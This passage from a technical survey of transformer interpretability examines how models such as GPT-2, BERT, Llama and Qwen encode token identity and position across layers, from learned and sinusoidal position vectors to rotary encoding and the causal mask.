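A joined word can also replace its pieces. Kaplan and colleagues turned the states of multi-token words into new vocabulary entries for Llama-2-7B and adjusted only those entries. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly with the new entries, compared with 52.2% before. Later layers can thus work almost as well without the separate pieces, so erasing them would do little harm, but this does not mean the model has to erase them.

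The failed splits are the best reason to think that removing some of the last piece's information helps form the word. When the model continues "advance" + "d" with "raft", the "d" still acts as the start of a new word. This could be due to a failure to remove "d", but weak input from "advance" would explain it just as well. To test which is right, the last piece's embedding could be added back after layer 2 in successful splits. If the model still represented the whole word, it would only need to add the word's information, without removing the piece's. If canonicity fell much further than after adding a random vector of the same length, suppressing the piece would be part of forming the word.

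## Position in models that add a position vector

GPT-2 and BERT mark where each token stands by adding a vector to its embedding. The residual stream at position t therefore starts as

h_t(0) = e(x_t) + p_t

where e(x_t) is the token embedding and p_t is the position vector. BERT also adds its segment vector.

In the first transformer, published in 2017, Vaswani and colleagues computed p_t from fixed waves. For a state with d dimensions, coordinates 2k and 2k + 1 are

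p_t[2k] = sin(t / 10000^(2k/d))

p_t[2k+1] = cos(t / 10000^(2k/d))

Each pair of coordinates moves around a circle as t increases, and later pairs move more slowly. With four dimensions there are two pairs.

| Position t | Fast pair | Slow pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.84, 0.54) | (0.01, 1.00) |
| 2 | (0.91, −0.42) | (0.02, 1.00) |
| 6 | (−0.28, 0.96) | (0.06, 1.00) |

The fast pair separates neighbours but has almost returned to its starting point by position 6. The slow pair hardly changes from one position to the next but takes 628 positions to repeat. The inner product of two position vectors is

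p_t · p_s = Σ cos((t − s) / 10000^(2k/d))

with the sum over all pairs k, so it depends only on the distance between the positions. Moving one step along the text also rotates each pair by a fixed angle. A single matrix can therefore turn any p_t into the vector of the position before it, which is what a previous-token head needs.

GPT-2 and BERT instead use a table with one row per position, learned during training along with the other weights. The table has a fixed length, so later positions have no row, and its design does not require neighbouring rows to be similar.

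### Finding the nth token in BERT

The best-known early result on what happens to p_t comes from *Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019). They trained linear classifiers on the states of BERT-base to find the nth token of a sentence, for n from 2 to 9. They left out n = 1 because BERT's first token is always the same special marker. A classifier scores each state separately, and its answer is the token with the highest score in the sentence. The data were newspaper sentences of 10 to 30 tokens, 21,142 for training and 2,999 for testing. Guessing would be right 3–10% of the time, depending on sentence length.

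Lin and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each of the 12 layers, on the input vectors, and on the input vectors without p_t. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the full input vectors and on layers 1 to 3. On layers 4 to 12, it fell sharply as n increased. Accuracy was by far the lowest on the input vectors without p_t. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact values.

Lin and colleagues concluded that BERT loses a significant amount of position information between layers 3 and 4, possibly in favour of information about sentence structure. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, described this finding as a decrease in knowledge of word order around layer 4. Brunner and colleagues used the same finding to argue that their token decoder did not rely only on position information.

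A second experiment supports the idea that structure becomes easier to read at about this depth. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to find a sentence's main auxiliary verb, using only sentences in which it was also the first auxiliary, such as "the cat will sleep". They then tested the classifiers on sentences such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", where the first auxiliary, "can", is not the main one. On BERT-base, accuracy was nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11. However, a 768-dimensional state can hold both structure and position, so the matching depths don't show that one replaced the other.

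Accuracy on the nth-token test can also fall because position comes to occupy fewer directions, even if every state still determines its position. Suppose the state at the nth token stores n in one coordinate and nothing else about position. A linear regression could recover n without error, but a linear classifier's score would have the form an + b, which is highest at one end of the sentence, so it could never pick out the fifth of ten tokens. If a second coordinate held n², the classifier could use the score 10n − n², which peaks at n = 5.

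Lin and colleagues give another reason for the decline with n. Only a few parts of speech commonly begin a sentence, so a classifier can use grammatical information to identify early tokens, but this information is less useful for identifying later ones.

### The average effect of position

A probe tests only the readout it was trained for. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, instead measured how the average state depends on position. For text c and position t, they write the state at a given layer as

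h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the mean state over all texts and positions. The position component pos(t) is the mean state at position t minus μ, and the context component ctx(c) is the mean state in text c minus μ. The residual is the state minus μ, pos(t) and ctx(c).

For example, suppose states are single numbers, and one text has the states 1 and 5 at its two positions while another has 3 and 11. The overall mean is 5. The means at the two positions are 2 and 8, so the position components are −3 and +3. The means of the two texts are 3 and 7, so the context components are −2 and +2. The state 11 is the sum of the overall mean 5, the position component 3, the context component 2, and a residual of 1.

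Song and Zhong applied this to texts of 512 tokens. They left out the first token because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the results. The table shows two of their measures on web text. Relative norm compares the strongest direction of the position component with the strongest direction of all the variation between states. Stable rank estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the position component. It is 3 when the component has three equally strong directions and close to 1 when one direction dominates.

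| Layer | GPT-2 relative norm | GPT-2 stable rank | BERT relative norm | BERT stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0.47 | 9.19 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 0.55 | 7.63 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.76 | 4.73 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.10 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 0.97 | 3.16 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 1.96 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 2.24 | 0.66 | 2.22 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 2.15 |

A relative norm of 1.00 means that position causes the largest single pattern of variation, but not all of the variation, since GPT-2's input states also contain complete token embeddings. The value also depends on the text. By layer 8 of GPT-2, it had fallen to 0.49 on program code, compared with 0.97 on web text. At the input of Llama 2, which adds no position vector, it was only 0.04, so the high input values for GPT-2 and BERT come from p_t.

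In BERT, the relative norm rises from layer 3 to layer 4, where the nth-token classifiers begin to fail. Position remains prominent but is concentrated in fewer directions than at the input, which would make single positions harder to identify. This does not fully explain the classifiers' failure, because the stable rank falls gradually, without a sharp drop at layer 4. The two studies also differ in scale. A component that varies slowly over 512 positions can show roughly how far into a text a token is without distinguishing the fifth token from the sixth. This weakens Brunner and colleagues' defence of their decoder.

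In GPT-2, the position component stays strong through about the first two thirds of the layers and then fades. This fits Voita and colleagues' finding that position has less effect on the distances between states in the upper layers. Song and Zhong suggest that position is no longer needed in the last layer because that layer leads directly to the output. Part of the final drop may also come from the final normalisation, which rescales each coordinate, since the Hugging Face implementation they used returns GPT-2's last state after this step.

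### A smooth curve that the layers rewrite

The position component forms a smooth curve, often a spiral, when plotted along its two strongest directions. Song and Zhong found this shape in most layers, although it can collapse in the last few. To measure the smoothness, they computed the cosine similarity between the position components of every two positions and split the resulting table into waves of different frequencies. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies in each direction of the table accounted for 95.4% of its squared values, and the ten lowest for 99.7%. The sinusoidal vectors of 2017 put less weight on low frequencies, so GPT-2 did not simply learn a copy of them.

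They also proved that smoothness of this kind forces the component into few dimensions. If G is the T × T table of similarities, k low-frequency waves can reproduce it with an error of at most

6Δ_m / (8k)^m

where the error is the largest singular value of the difference, divided by T, and Δ_m measures how abruptly G changes at order m. With m = 2, doubling the number of waves reduces this limit to a quarter.

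Song and Zhong reject the explanation that the curve at the input persists simply because residual connections carry p_t forward. When they ran GPT-2 on 512 random tokens, the average state was 10.9 times as long after the first layer as at the input, and its cosine similarity to the input state was close to zero. The low similarity is weak evidence by itself, because adding a perpendicular vector that makes a state 10.9 times as long reduces the similarity to 0.09 without removing anything. The dramatic growth of the position component across the layers is stronger evidence. An unchanged p_t cannot grow, so the layers must be adding further vectors that depend on position.

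The attention scores suggest how heads use these vectors. Song and Zhong split each score into terms for position and everything else, much as Kamoda and colleagues did for GPT-2's first layer, but at every depth. The position–position term dominated in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the term without position dominated in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term was highest between a position and itself for over 80% of positions. Because the curve is smooth, nearby positions also score highly. These heads were most common in the early layers.

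### What an average can miss

A state can still contain position information when its position component is small. Suppose a coordinate holds the position t for half of the tokens and −t for the other half. Its average at every position is zero, so the position component is zero, but anyone who knows the token can read t exactly. In the decomposition, this information would be in the residual, which Song and Zhong did not study closely. The injectivity theorem implies that GPT-2's final state still determines the whole prompt, including its length and therefore the position of its last token, even where the relative norm has fallen to 0.08. The theorem does not cover BERT.

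The position and context components are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05 in GPT-2 and BERT. Position and token identity may still share directions, because the context component is an average over a whole text and mainly reflects its topic. Much of what distinguishes one token from another is in the residual.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Positional Encoding in Transformers*, go further and argue that no division into subspaces can completely separate position from content, because position vectors are not perpendicular to token embeddings. But a linear map can separate directions that are not perpendicular. In the sum a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), for example, the two directions are 45 degrees apart, but the second coordinate equals b and the first minus the second equals a. A linear map fails to separate position from content only if token embeddings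 also vary along the position directions, which is likely to some degree when tens of thousands of embeddings share 768 dimensions.

### Subtracting the position vector

Gu and colleagues tested whether the original position vector still matters at each depth by subtracting it from the hidden states and measuring the effect on accuracy. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

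The experiment used small causal transformers with 6 layers, 16 heads per layer and 256-dimensional states. Each input had at most 128 tokens, including two trigger words, and the model had to output the distance between them. The dataset had 100,000 examples, 70% of which were used for training. The task depends heavily on position, and a model without position encoding got only 3.5% of answers right.

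In the model that only adds a position vector at the input, subtracting this vector lowered accuracy more than subtracting the random one. Gu and colleagues also trained a hybrid that adds the vector at the input and uses rotary encoding inside attention at every layer. In the hybrid, the difference disappeared after layer 2. They plot the accuracies without giving exact values, so the curves are more useful for comparison than for estimating the size of the effect.

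A separate test on the hybrid fits this result. Disabling any single attention head in the first layer did not affect its overall performance, but from the second layer onwards one head was essential, as in the first layer of models with only rotary encoding. The hybrid therefore seems to use the added vector at the start and then switch to the rotations.

The experiment measures how sensitive the remaining layers are to one direction, not whether the vector is still there. The hybrid's later layers may still contain the vector without using it, because attention gets the distance between tokens from the rotations anyway. In the additive model, earlier layers may have already cancelled p_t. Subtracting it again would then leave −p_t in the state, and a later layer sensitive to this direction would behave differently.

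Even if p_t were lost completely, the model could still represent position in other forms. An MLP can compute a new vector from p_t before a later layer removes p_t. An attention head can also read the position vectors at other positions and write a result that depends on the current token's position. Lin and colleagues point out that in BERT all such information comes from the position vectors, because without them shuffling the input tokens would only shuffle the states in the same way.

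It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. The correct answer in this task is a distance, so position remains useful until late in the model, whereas next-word prediction often doesn't require it near the output. GPT-2 also has twice as many layers and three times as many dimensions as the model used here, and takes far longer inputs. Its states grow so much that p_t would be a small part of them after the first layer, so subtracting p_t might have little effect even if position still mattered.

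A better test for GPT-2 would use the position component that Song and Zhong measured at each layer, because it has the size and direction of the position signal at that depth. Replacing one position's component with another's would keep the state close to those the model normally produces. If the attention heads that normally attend to neighbouring tokens then attended to tokens near the new position, the model would be using the rewritten form of position, whether or not the original vector was still present.

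## Position in models with rotary encoding or none

Llama, Qwen and most other recent open causal models use rotary encoding instead of an added position vector. To compute an attention score, a head maps the state at the current position t to a query vector q and the state at an earlier position i to a key vector k, then takes their inner product. Rotary encoding first turns each vector by an angle proportional to its position. For a head with two dimensions, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, write the score as

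score = R(tθ)q · R(iθ)k = q · R((i − t)θ)k

where R(φ) rotates a vector by the angle φ. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the result.

Suppose θ is 30° and both q and k are (1, 0). A query at position 5 turns by 150° and a key at position 3 by 90°, so the angle between them is 60° and the score is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103, both vectors turn by a further 3,000°, so the score is still 0.5. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 such pairs of coordinates, each with its own angle per step, and the full score is the sum over all pairs.

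A rotary head can therefore pick out the previous position directly. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves this and shows that a single head without position encoding cannot do it, because it scores tokens by content alone and so gives every copy in a run of repeated tokens the same weight. The rotary head's ability to pick out the previous position is consistent with the earlier finding that rotary models join word pieces in shallower layers than models with learned position vectors.

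Because of the causal mask, a model can process a token at position 50 differently from one at position 100 with the same surroundings, even if attention scores depend only on content and distance.

### How the causal mask encodes position

Suppose a head gives every visible position the same score. At the first position, the head can attend only to the first token, which receives a weight of 1. That token's weight falls to 0.1 at the tenth position and 0.01 at the hundredth. If the head copies the value 1 from the BOS token and 0 from every other token, its output at the t-th position is 1/t.

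Kazemnejad and colleagues use this construction to prove that one causal layer can compute absolute position without any position encoding, because an MLP can turn 1/t into t. Later layers can then compute distances, since the inner product of a query containing (1, −t) and a key containing (i, 1) includes i − t. The proof uses hand-set weights, so it doesn't show that training produces them.

The head can produce this signal only if the first token is distinguishable from the others. In the earlier example of "a a" without a BOS token, every average is the same, so the averages carry no information about position. The difference between neighboring values of 1/t also shrinks along the sequence, from 0.5 between the first and second positions to about 0.0001 between the hundredth and the next, and rounding eventually hides it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in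 Transformers* (2024) therefore treats 1/t as a weaker resource than the separate position vectors of an additive model.

Position information appears even before training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors to untrained models and trained a small non-linear probe to predict each vector's position in a sequence of 512. The probe succeeded, and did better on models with more layers. Attention in an untrained model is almost uniform, so its output at position m is an average of m unrelated vectors. The variance of this average is proportional to 1/m. For a model with 768 dimensions and GPT-2's usual initialisation, their formula gives a variance of about 0.094/m per coordinate.

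This signal remains after layer normalisation. The residual stream contains the original input vector as well as attention's output, and the input vector's variance is 0.0004 at every position. By the same formula, attention supplies 99.6% of the state's variance at position 1, 70% at position 100 and 32% at position 500. Layer normalisation rescales the whole state to the same variance at every position, which leaves these proportions unchanged.

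Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) point out in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* that averaging also makes neighbouring states similar. If the inputs are perpendicular vectors of equal length and attention is uniform, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions j and k, with j before k, is √(j/k). The average at position 100 then has a similarity of 0.995 to the average at position 99, 0.71 to that at position 50 and 0.1 to that at position 1. Each similarity is between two states, so a model would have to compare several positions to use this information.

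### Trained models without position encoding

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained causal models with 1.3 billion parameters on text from The Pile. The model without position encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned position vectors, 12.93 for sinusoidal ones and 12.51 for ALiBi. *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) had already reported lower perplexities without position encoding than with sinusoidal vectors.

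Masked language models depend on position encoding far more than causal ones do. Haviv and colleagues trained a masked model without it and got a perplexity of 147.18, compared with 4.06 with learned position vectors. Without a causal mask, every position can attend to the same set of tokens, so uniform attention produces the same average at every position.

They then trained a small non-linear probe on each layer of the causal models to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. In the model without position encoding, the first layer's probe did no better than a random baseline. That model's probes were more accurate than the ALiBi model's by the fourth layer, and about as accurate as those of the model with learned vectors by the middle layers. Accuracy dropped substantially in the final layers of every model. Predictions were more precise near the start of the text, which is consistent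 with a signal that fades like 1/t.

The probe's failure at the first layer probably reflects a limit of the probe more than a lack of position information in the state. When Chi and colleagues trained a model without position encoding on web text, the predicted fall in variance held most closely in the lowest layer. They suggest that probes do badly there because the variances are tiny and hard to learn from. The variance no longer followed the prediction in higher layers, but the probes of Haviv and colleagues worked best in those layers. The two groups studied different models, but the results suggest that training leads the layers to re-encode position in a form that probes can read more easily.

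Zuo and colleagues found a similar change in small six-layer models trained on four tasks, such as adding numbers or reversing a string of digits. For each state, they compared pairs of earlier positions and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar state.

| States | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.47–0.49 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
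| Trained models | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.76–0.85 |

One causal layer can put the states roughly in order of position, and training weakens this order in the upper layers. In trained models, the lengths of the states, which reflect their variance, lost their order in much earlier layers. In one example, their order was reversed in the last layer. These models therefore cannot store position through variance alone.

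To test whether the model uses word order, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token. The loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. If the loss is in nats, a uniform guess over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would score 10.8, so shuffling made the context useless. The model therefore depends strongly on word order, but shuffling also breaks up words and phrases, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of absolute position.

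Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns instead. In every layer, their models without position encoding attended most like models with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned bias to each attention score according to the distance between tokens, and least like models with rotary or additive encoding. This is consistent with the probe results, because a model can first compute absolute positions and then subtract them to get relative ones, as in the proof.

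### Absolute position in rotary language models

Rotary models also have a causal mask, so the same kind of counting is open to them. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how far attention scores in trained rotary models depart from the distance-only formula. For each head, they first fitted the score from position i to an earlier position j using distance alone, with a free value for every distance:

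score(i, j) = f(i − j) + error

They then added the absolute positions i and j as linear predictors. The leakage is the resulting increase in R², the share of the variation in scores that the fit explains. On Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the average leakage per head was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, although one Mistral head reached 0.24. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave about the same leakage as real text, so the way articles typically begin cannot be the cause.

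Ruscio and colleagues identify two sources. One is the softmax, which turns scores into weights by dividing by a sum over the visible positions. Counting from zero, this gives

weight(i, j) = exp f(i − j) / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = exp f(0) + … + exp f(i)

Suppose exp f is 1 at distance zero and halves with every step. The sum Zᵢ is then 1 at the first position, 1.5 at the second and 1.75 at the third, and it approaches 2. A token's weight on itself therefore falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0.57 and approaches 0.5. The scores depend only on distance, but the weights also depend on how close the token is to the start. The other source is position information that earlier layers have written into the residual stream. This information enters the queries and keys, and the rotations do not cancel it.

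To separate the causal mask's contribution to the leakage from the residual stream's, researchers removed the mask from every layer without retraining the models. They attributed the leakage that remained to the residual stream and the rest to the mask.

| Model | Leakage with mask | Leakage without mask | Residual share, whole model | Residual share, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.09 | 0.15–0.30 throughout |
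| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.35 | 0.50–0.70 throughout |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.12 | about 0.50 at layer 0, 0.85–0.90 by layer 25 of 32 |

The last two columns are inconsistent. The whole-model share is an average of the layer shares, weighted by each layer's leakage, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them, but in all three models it is below the lowest. The layer figures may still indicate that the residual share is stable with depth in Qwen and Llama and rises in Mistral, but their absolute values are unreliable.

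Ruscio and colleagues attribute Mistral's rise to sliding-window attention, which limits each position to a fixed number of recent tokens. The original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, so it would not have restricted attention in passages of 256 tokens. They also attribute Qwen's low share to its modified rotation frequencies, but the models also differ in training data, size and use of a BOS token.

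The split also assumes that the two contributions add together. Ruscio and colleagues call this approximate, because a model trained with a mask computes different states without one. As an indirect check, they disabled the rotations in one test and scrambled them in another, expecting both changes to raise the leakage by the same factor. The two factors were similar in Llama (2.9 and 2.7) and Mistral (2.1 in both tests), but further apart in Qwen (3.2 and 2.4).

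Some position information remains in the softmax even without the mask. Every position attends to the same number of tokens, but at different distances. In the halving example, the sum approaches 2 at the start of a long text, where all the other tokens lie on one side, and 3 in the middle, where they lie on both. This difference could explain some of the leakage that Ruscio and colleagues attribute to the residual stream.

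Another difficulty is that the leakage is defined on scores, whereas the mask acts when the model converts scores to weights. In the first layer, the model computes scores directly from the token embeddings and the rotations, so removing the mask cannot change them, and the residual share should be 1. The reported value for Mistral is about 0.50, which suggests that the measurement did not quite follow its definition. In later layers, the mask can change a score only by changing the states used to compute it, so both supposed sources reach the score through the residual stream.

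The most secure finding is that the leakage is concentrated near the start of the text.

| Position of the query | Llama, mask | Llama, no mask | Mistral, mask | Mistral, no mask | Qwen, mask | Qwen, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
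| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

After the first 25 positions, absolute position has very little linear effect on the scores. The states at these later positions may still contain position information that attention does not use, or uses nonlinearly. The position information also does not seem to depend on any single direction. When Ruscio and colleagues took the states of Llama-3.2-1B and removed the direction that best predicted position, leakage fell by only 3%.

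### The first position as a fixed reference

Under a causal mask, position 0 can attend only to itself, so its state depends only on the first token. In models that begin every text with a BOS token, this state is therefore the same at each layer for every text, as Ruscio and colleagues confirmed on eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In Llama, the vector's length grew from 1.1 at the input to about 594 by layer 5 and stayed there until at least layer 20.

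Many heads direct much of their attention to position 0, which researchers call an attention sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, the head that attended most to BOS placed an average of 92% of its attention there. Position 0 still received up to 59%, so the sink did not depend entirely on the BOS token. Qwen, which does not add a BOS token, had a strong sink at position 0 even though the token there varied.

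In Qwen, the sink therefore spreads information about the first token. Ruscio and colleagues ran 300 prompts that differed only in this token and recorded the heads' outputs at position 64. For two heads in layer 5, the token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of their output. Information about an input token can thus become easy to decode far from that token simply because many heads attend to it.

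Repeated attention also favours early tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that rotary encoding slightly reduces the influence of distant tokens within a layer, but the causal mask counteracts this over many layers, so deeper models are more biased towards early tokens.

To test whether position 0 contributes to the leakage, Ruscio and colleagues took Llama-3.2-3B with the causal mask removed and replaced the BOS embedding with that of a random token. Leakage at the first five positions fell from 0.115 to 0.068, or by about 40%. This drop of 0.047 is only 16% of the leakage with the mask in place, which was 0.288. Without the mask, position 0 can also attend to the rest of the text, so its computation is no longer closed. The experiment therefore shows that the BOS embedding affects the leakage that remains without the mask, but not that the closed computation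 causes it.

Replacing the state at position 0 in layer 11 with an average of states from the middle of the same text reduced the leakage by 22%, but doing so in every layer increased it by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the increase to the replacements varying from prompt to prompt, where the model normally has a constant. They do not explain the other 60% of the remaining leakage.

### Additive and rotary encoding in image models

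Switching the rotations off in some layers makes it easier to test whether rotary models store position once or keep recomputing it. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, did this in image transformers, which divide a picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. They shuffled the patches' content but kept the position signals in place, then measured how well the similarity between two patches' states matched their closeness on the grid.

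In Mannes and colleagues' main additive model, this spatial structure was present at the input and reached 93% of its peak by block 2 of 12. In four rotary models, it began near zero and reached 68–100% of its peak by block 4. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits states into rarely active features, to find about 20 position features in each additive model. When they set these features to zero at block 2, the structure did not recover in any later block. But when they switched off all rotations in only the first six blocks of the rotary models, the later blocks rebuilt 50–71% of the normal structure.

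A model trained with both added position vectors and rotary encoding relied on the vectors in early blocks and on the rotations in later ones. Without the rotations, its spatial structure stayed normal through block 6 and then fell to 0.09 by block 11, compared with 0.43 in the intact model. Without the added vectors, its spatial structure was near zero until block 3 and then rose to 0.42. Similarly, in the small text model with both encodings, subtracting the added vector stopped having a specific effect after layer 2.

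With the rotations turned off, a linear probe still identified a patch's exact position 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% in the intact model, but image classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The model evidently needed the rotations to attend to the right places, even though its states still contained position information.

These image models have no causal mask, so those with rotary encoding must get absolute position from elsewhere. Probes at block 4 identified the row or column with 95–100% accuracy for patches at the image border but only 14–56% in the interior. Blocking attention to non-image tokens still left border accuracy at 72–91%. A patch at the left edge has no neighbours to its left, which changes its attention weights. The ends of a text have the same effect when there is no causal mask, so a masked language model with rotary encoding could use both ends of its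 input to determine position.

Causal text models also apply the rotations again in every layer, so they too can rebuild position information. Their mask also provides position information, so they might recover more than the image models did. But they have to represent order across thousands of tokens rather than 14 rows and 14 columns. The percentages from image models therefore do not apply to text models, and switching off the early rotations in a text model could damage its word representations as well as its position information.

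### List order in text models

A controlled study of text models suggests that rotations in the middle layers matter for position. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared three versions of a 30-layer causal model with 665 million parameters. One used rotary encoding and full attention in every layer. Another limited attention to a window of 128 tokens in half its layers. The third had the same windows but no position encoding in the layers with full attention.

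The models were given lists of 20 statements that assigned objects to lettered boxes, such as a hat to box B. Two linear probes were applied to the state at each box letter as it entered layer 15. One predicted the statement's place in the list, and the other predicted which of 82 objects was assigned to the box. The table shows the probes' accuracy for models trained on contexts of 16,000 tokens, and for the same models after further training on contexts of 32,000.

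| Model | List position, 16K | List position, 32K | Object, 16K | Object, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary, full attention | 94.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Rotary, half the layers windowed | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Windowed, no encoding in full-attention layers | 82.7% | 83.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Windows alone lowered the score by two or three points, and removing the rotations from the full-attention layers lowered it by about nine more. The second probe tests information about a preceding token, because the object's name comes before the box letter, and this information was equally easy to decode in all three models. The layers without rotations therefore made order harder to recover, but not the preceding content.

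List position differs slightly from position in the text, but the two are closely related here because every statement has the same form. The probe could succeed by using either the approximate token position or a count of the items. An accuracy of 82.7% is far above the 5% expected from guessing, so the third model still had considerable information about order. Its windowed layers kept their rotations, and all its layers had a causal mask.

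The change also affected which information the models used to answer. Enouen and Galhotra copied states between prompts and checked whether the answer followed the item's position in the list or its content. Among the 16K models, 17.6% of answers followed list position with rotary encoding throughout, compared with 10.0% with position-free layers. The share that followed the named object rose from 56.6% to 68.6%. The researchers probed only layer 15, so it is unclear whether the third model forms the order of the list more slowly or represents it less precisely at every depth.

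## Whether layers overwrite the input or dilute it

Probes for the current token are least accurate around mid-depth, and token erasure makes the pieces of a word hard to decode even earlier. Layers could make tokens harder to decode by cancelling the token's original vector, or by adding so much else that the vector becomes a small part of the state. Because the residual stream is a sum, these two processes would produce different measurements.

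### The projection test

Let e be the embedding of the token at some position, and let u be the unit vector in the same direction. In a model that adds no position vector, the state's raw projection on u after layer l is

p(l) = u · h(l) = ‖e‖ + Σ u · w(k)

where w(k) is everything that layer k adds and the sum runs over layers 1 to l. Under pure dilution, every w(k) is perpendicular to u. The projection then keeps its initial value, while the cosine p(l)/‖h(l)‖ falls as the state gets longer. Under overwriting, some layers write against u, so the projection itself shrinks.

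Suppose the embedding has length 1, and each of 48 layers makes the state 4.5% longer by adding a vector perpendicular to everything already in it. Each added vector must be about 30% as long as the state, because √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30. After 48 layers, the state has a length of 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3. It still contains the whole embedding, but the cosine between the two is only 0.12.

Overwriting can produce the same cosine. In the right-hand case below, each layer divides the embedding's component by 1.045 and adds just enough new content to keep the state's length at 1.

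| After layer | Dilution: length | Dilution: projection | Overwriting: length | Overwriting: projection | Cosine in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 48 | 8.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If the added content points in the same direction in both cases, the next sublayer also receives the same input, because it normalises the state first. The two accounts therefore differ more in what the layers do than in how much of the token the next layer can read. However, overwriting can bring the projection to zero or make it negative, which dilution never does.

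The raw projection needs a control because token embeddings may share a component. A layer that writes along this component raises the projection for every token. Subtracting the state's average projection on other tokens' embeddings removes this effect. Even if the corrected projection stays constant, layers could have cancelled the input embedding and later written it back, for example when the context makes the token easy to guess.

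Either overwriting or re-encoding can make the projection fall, so the test distinguishes dilution from these two but doesn't distinguish them from each other.

### What dilution does to a readout

Diluting the input embedding to an eighth of the state's length does little harm by itself to a readout that compares the normalised state with every token's embedding and picks the best match. If the state has 1,600 dimensions, as in GPT-2 XL, and the embeddings and the layers' additions point in random directions, wrong tokens' scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√1600, or 0.025. The right token scores 0.12, the cosine from the example, which is 4.8 standard deviations above that average. It therefore beats all the others in a vocabulary of 50,257 about 97% of the time.

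The layers' additions make the input token much harder to identify if they share directions with the embeddings. If both were confined to the same 400 dimensions, the scores of wrong tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 390 wrong tokens would score higher than the right one. Nostalgebraist found many input tokens at ranks in the hundreds when applying the logit lens to GPT-2. If the additions mostly fell outside the embeddings' dimensions, they would barely affect the ranking.

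A layer can also add the vector of a particular wrong token, such as the one the model is about to predict. In the example, if the added component along that vector is longer than 1, a fixed readout scores the wrong token above the input token. A trained probe is less affected because it can subtract constant additions and ignore directions in which the additions vary.

### Growing states

The states of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grow by an average of about 4.5% per layer, as in the example. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked for such growth in more than 30 trained models. For each layer, they divided the state's length after the layer by its length before and took the logarithm, which is constant across layers if growth is exponential. Most of the models showed roughly exponential growth, which emerged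 during training. In untrained models, each layer moved the state roughly the same distance.

The state can grow without diluting the embedding. If a layer multiplies the whole state by 1.045, the state becomes 4.5% longer, but the embedding's component grows by the same factor, so the cosine between the state and the embedding stays the same. Dilution therefore depends on the direction of each layer's addition as well as its size.

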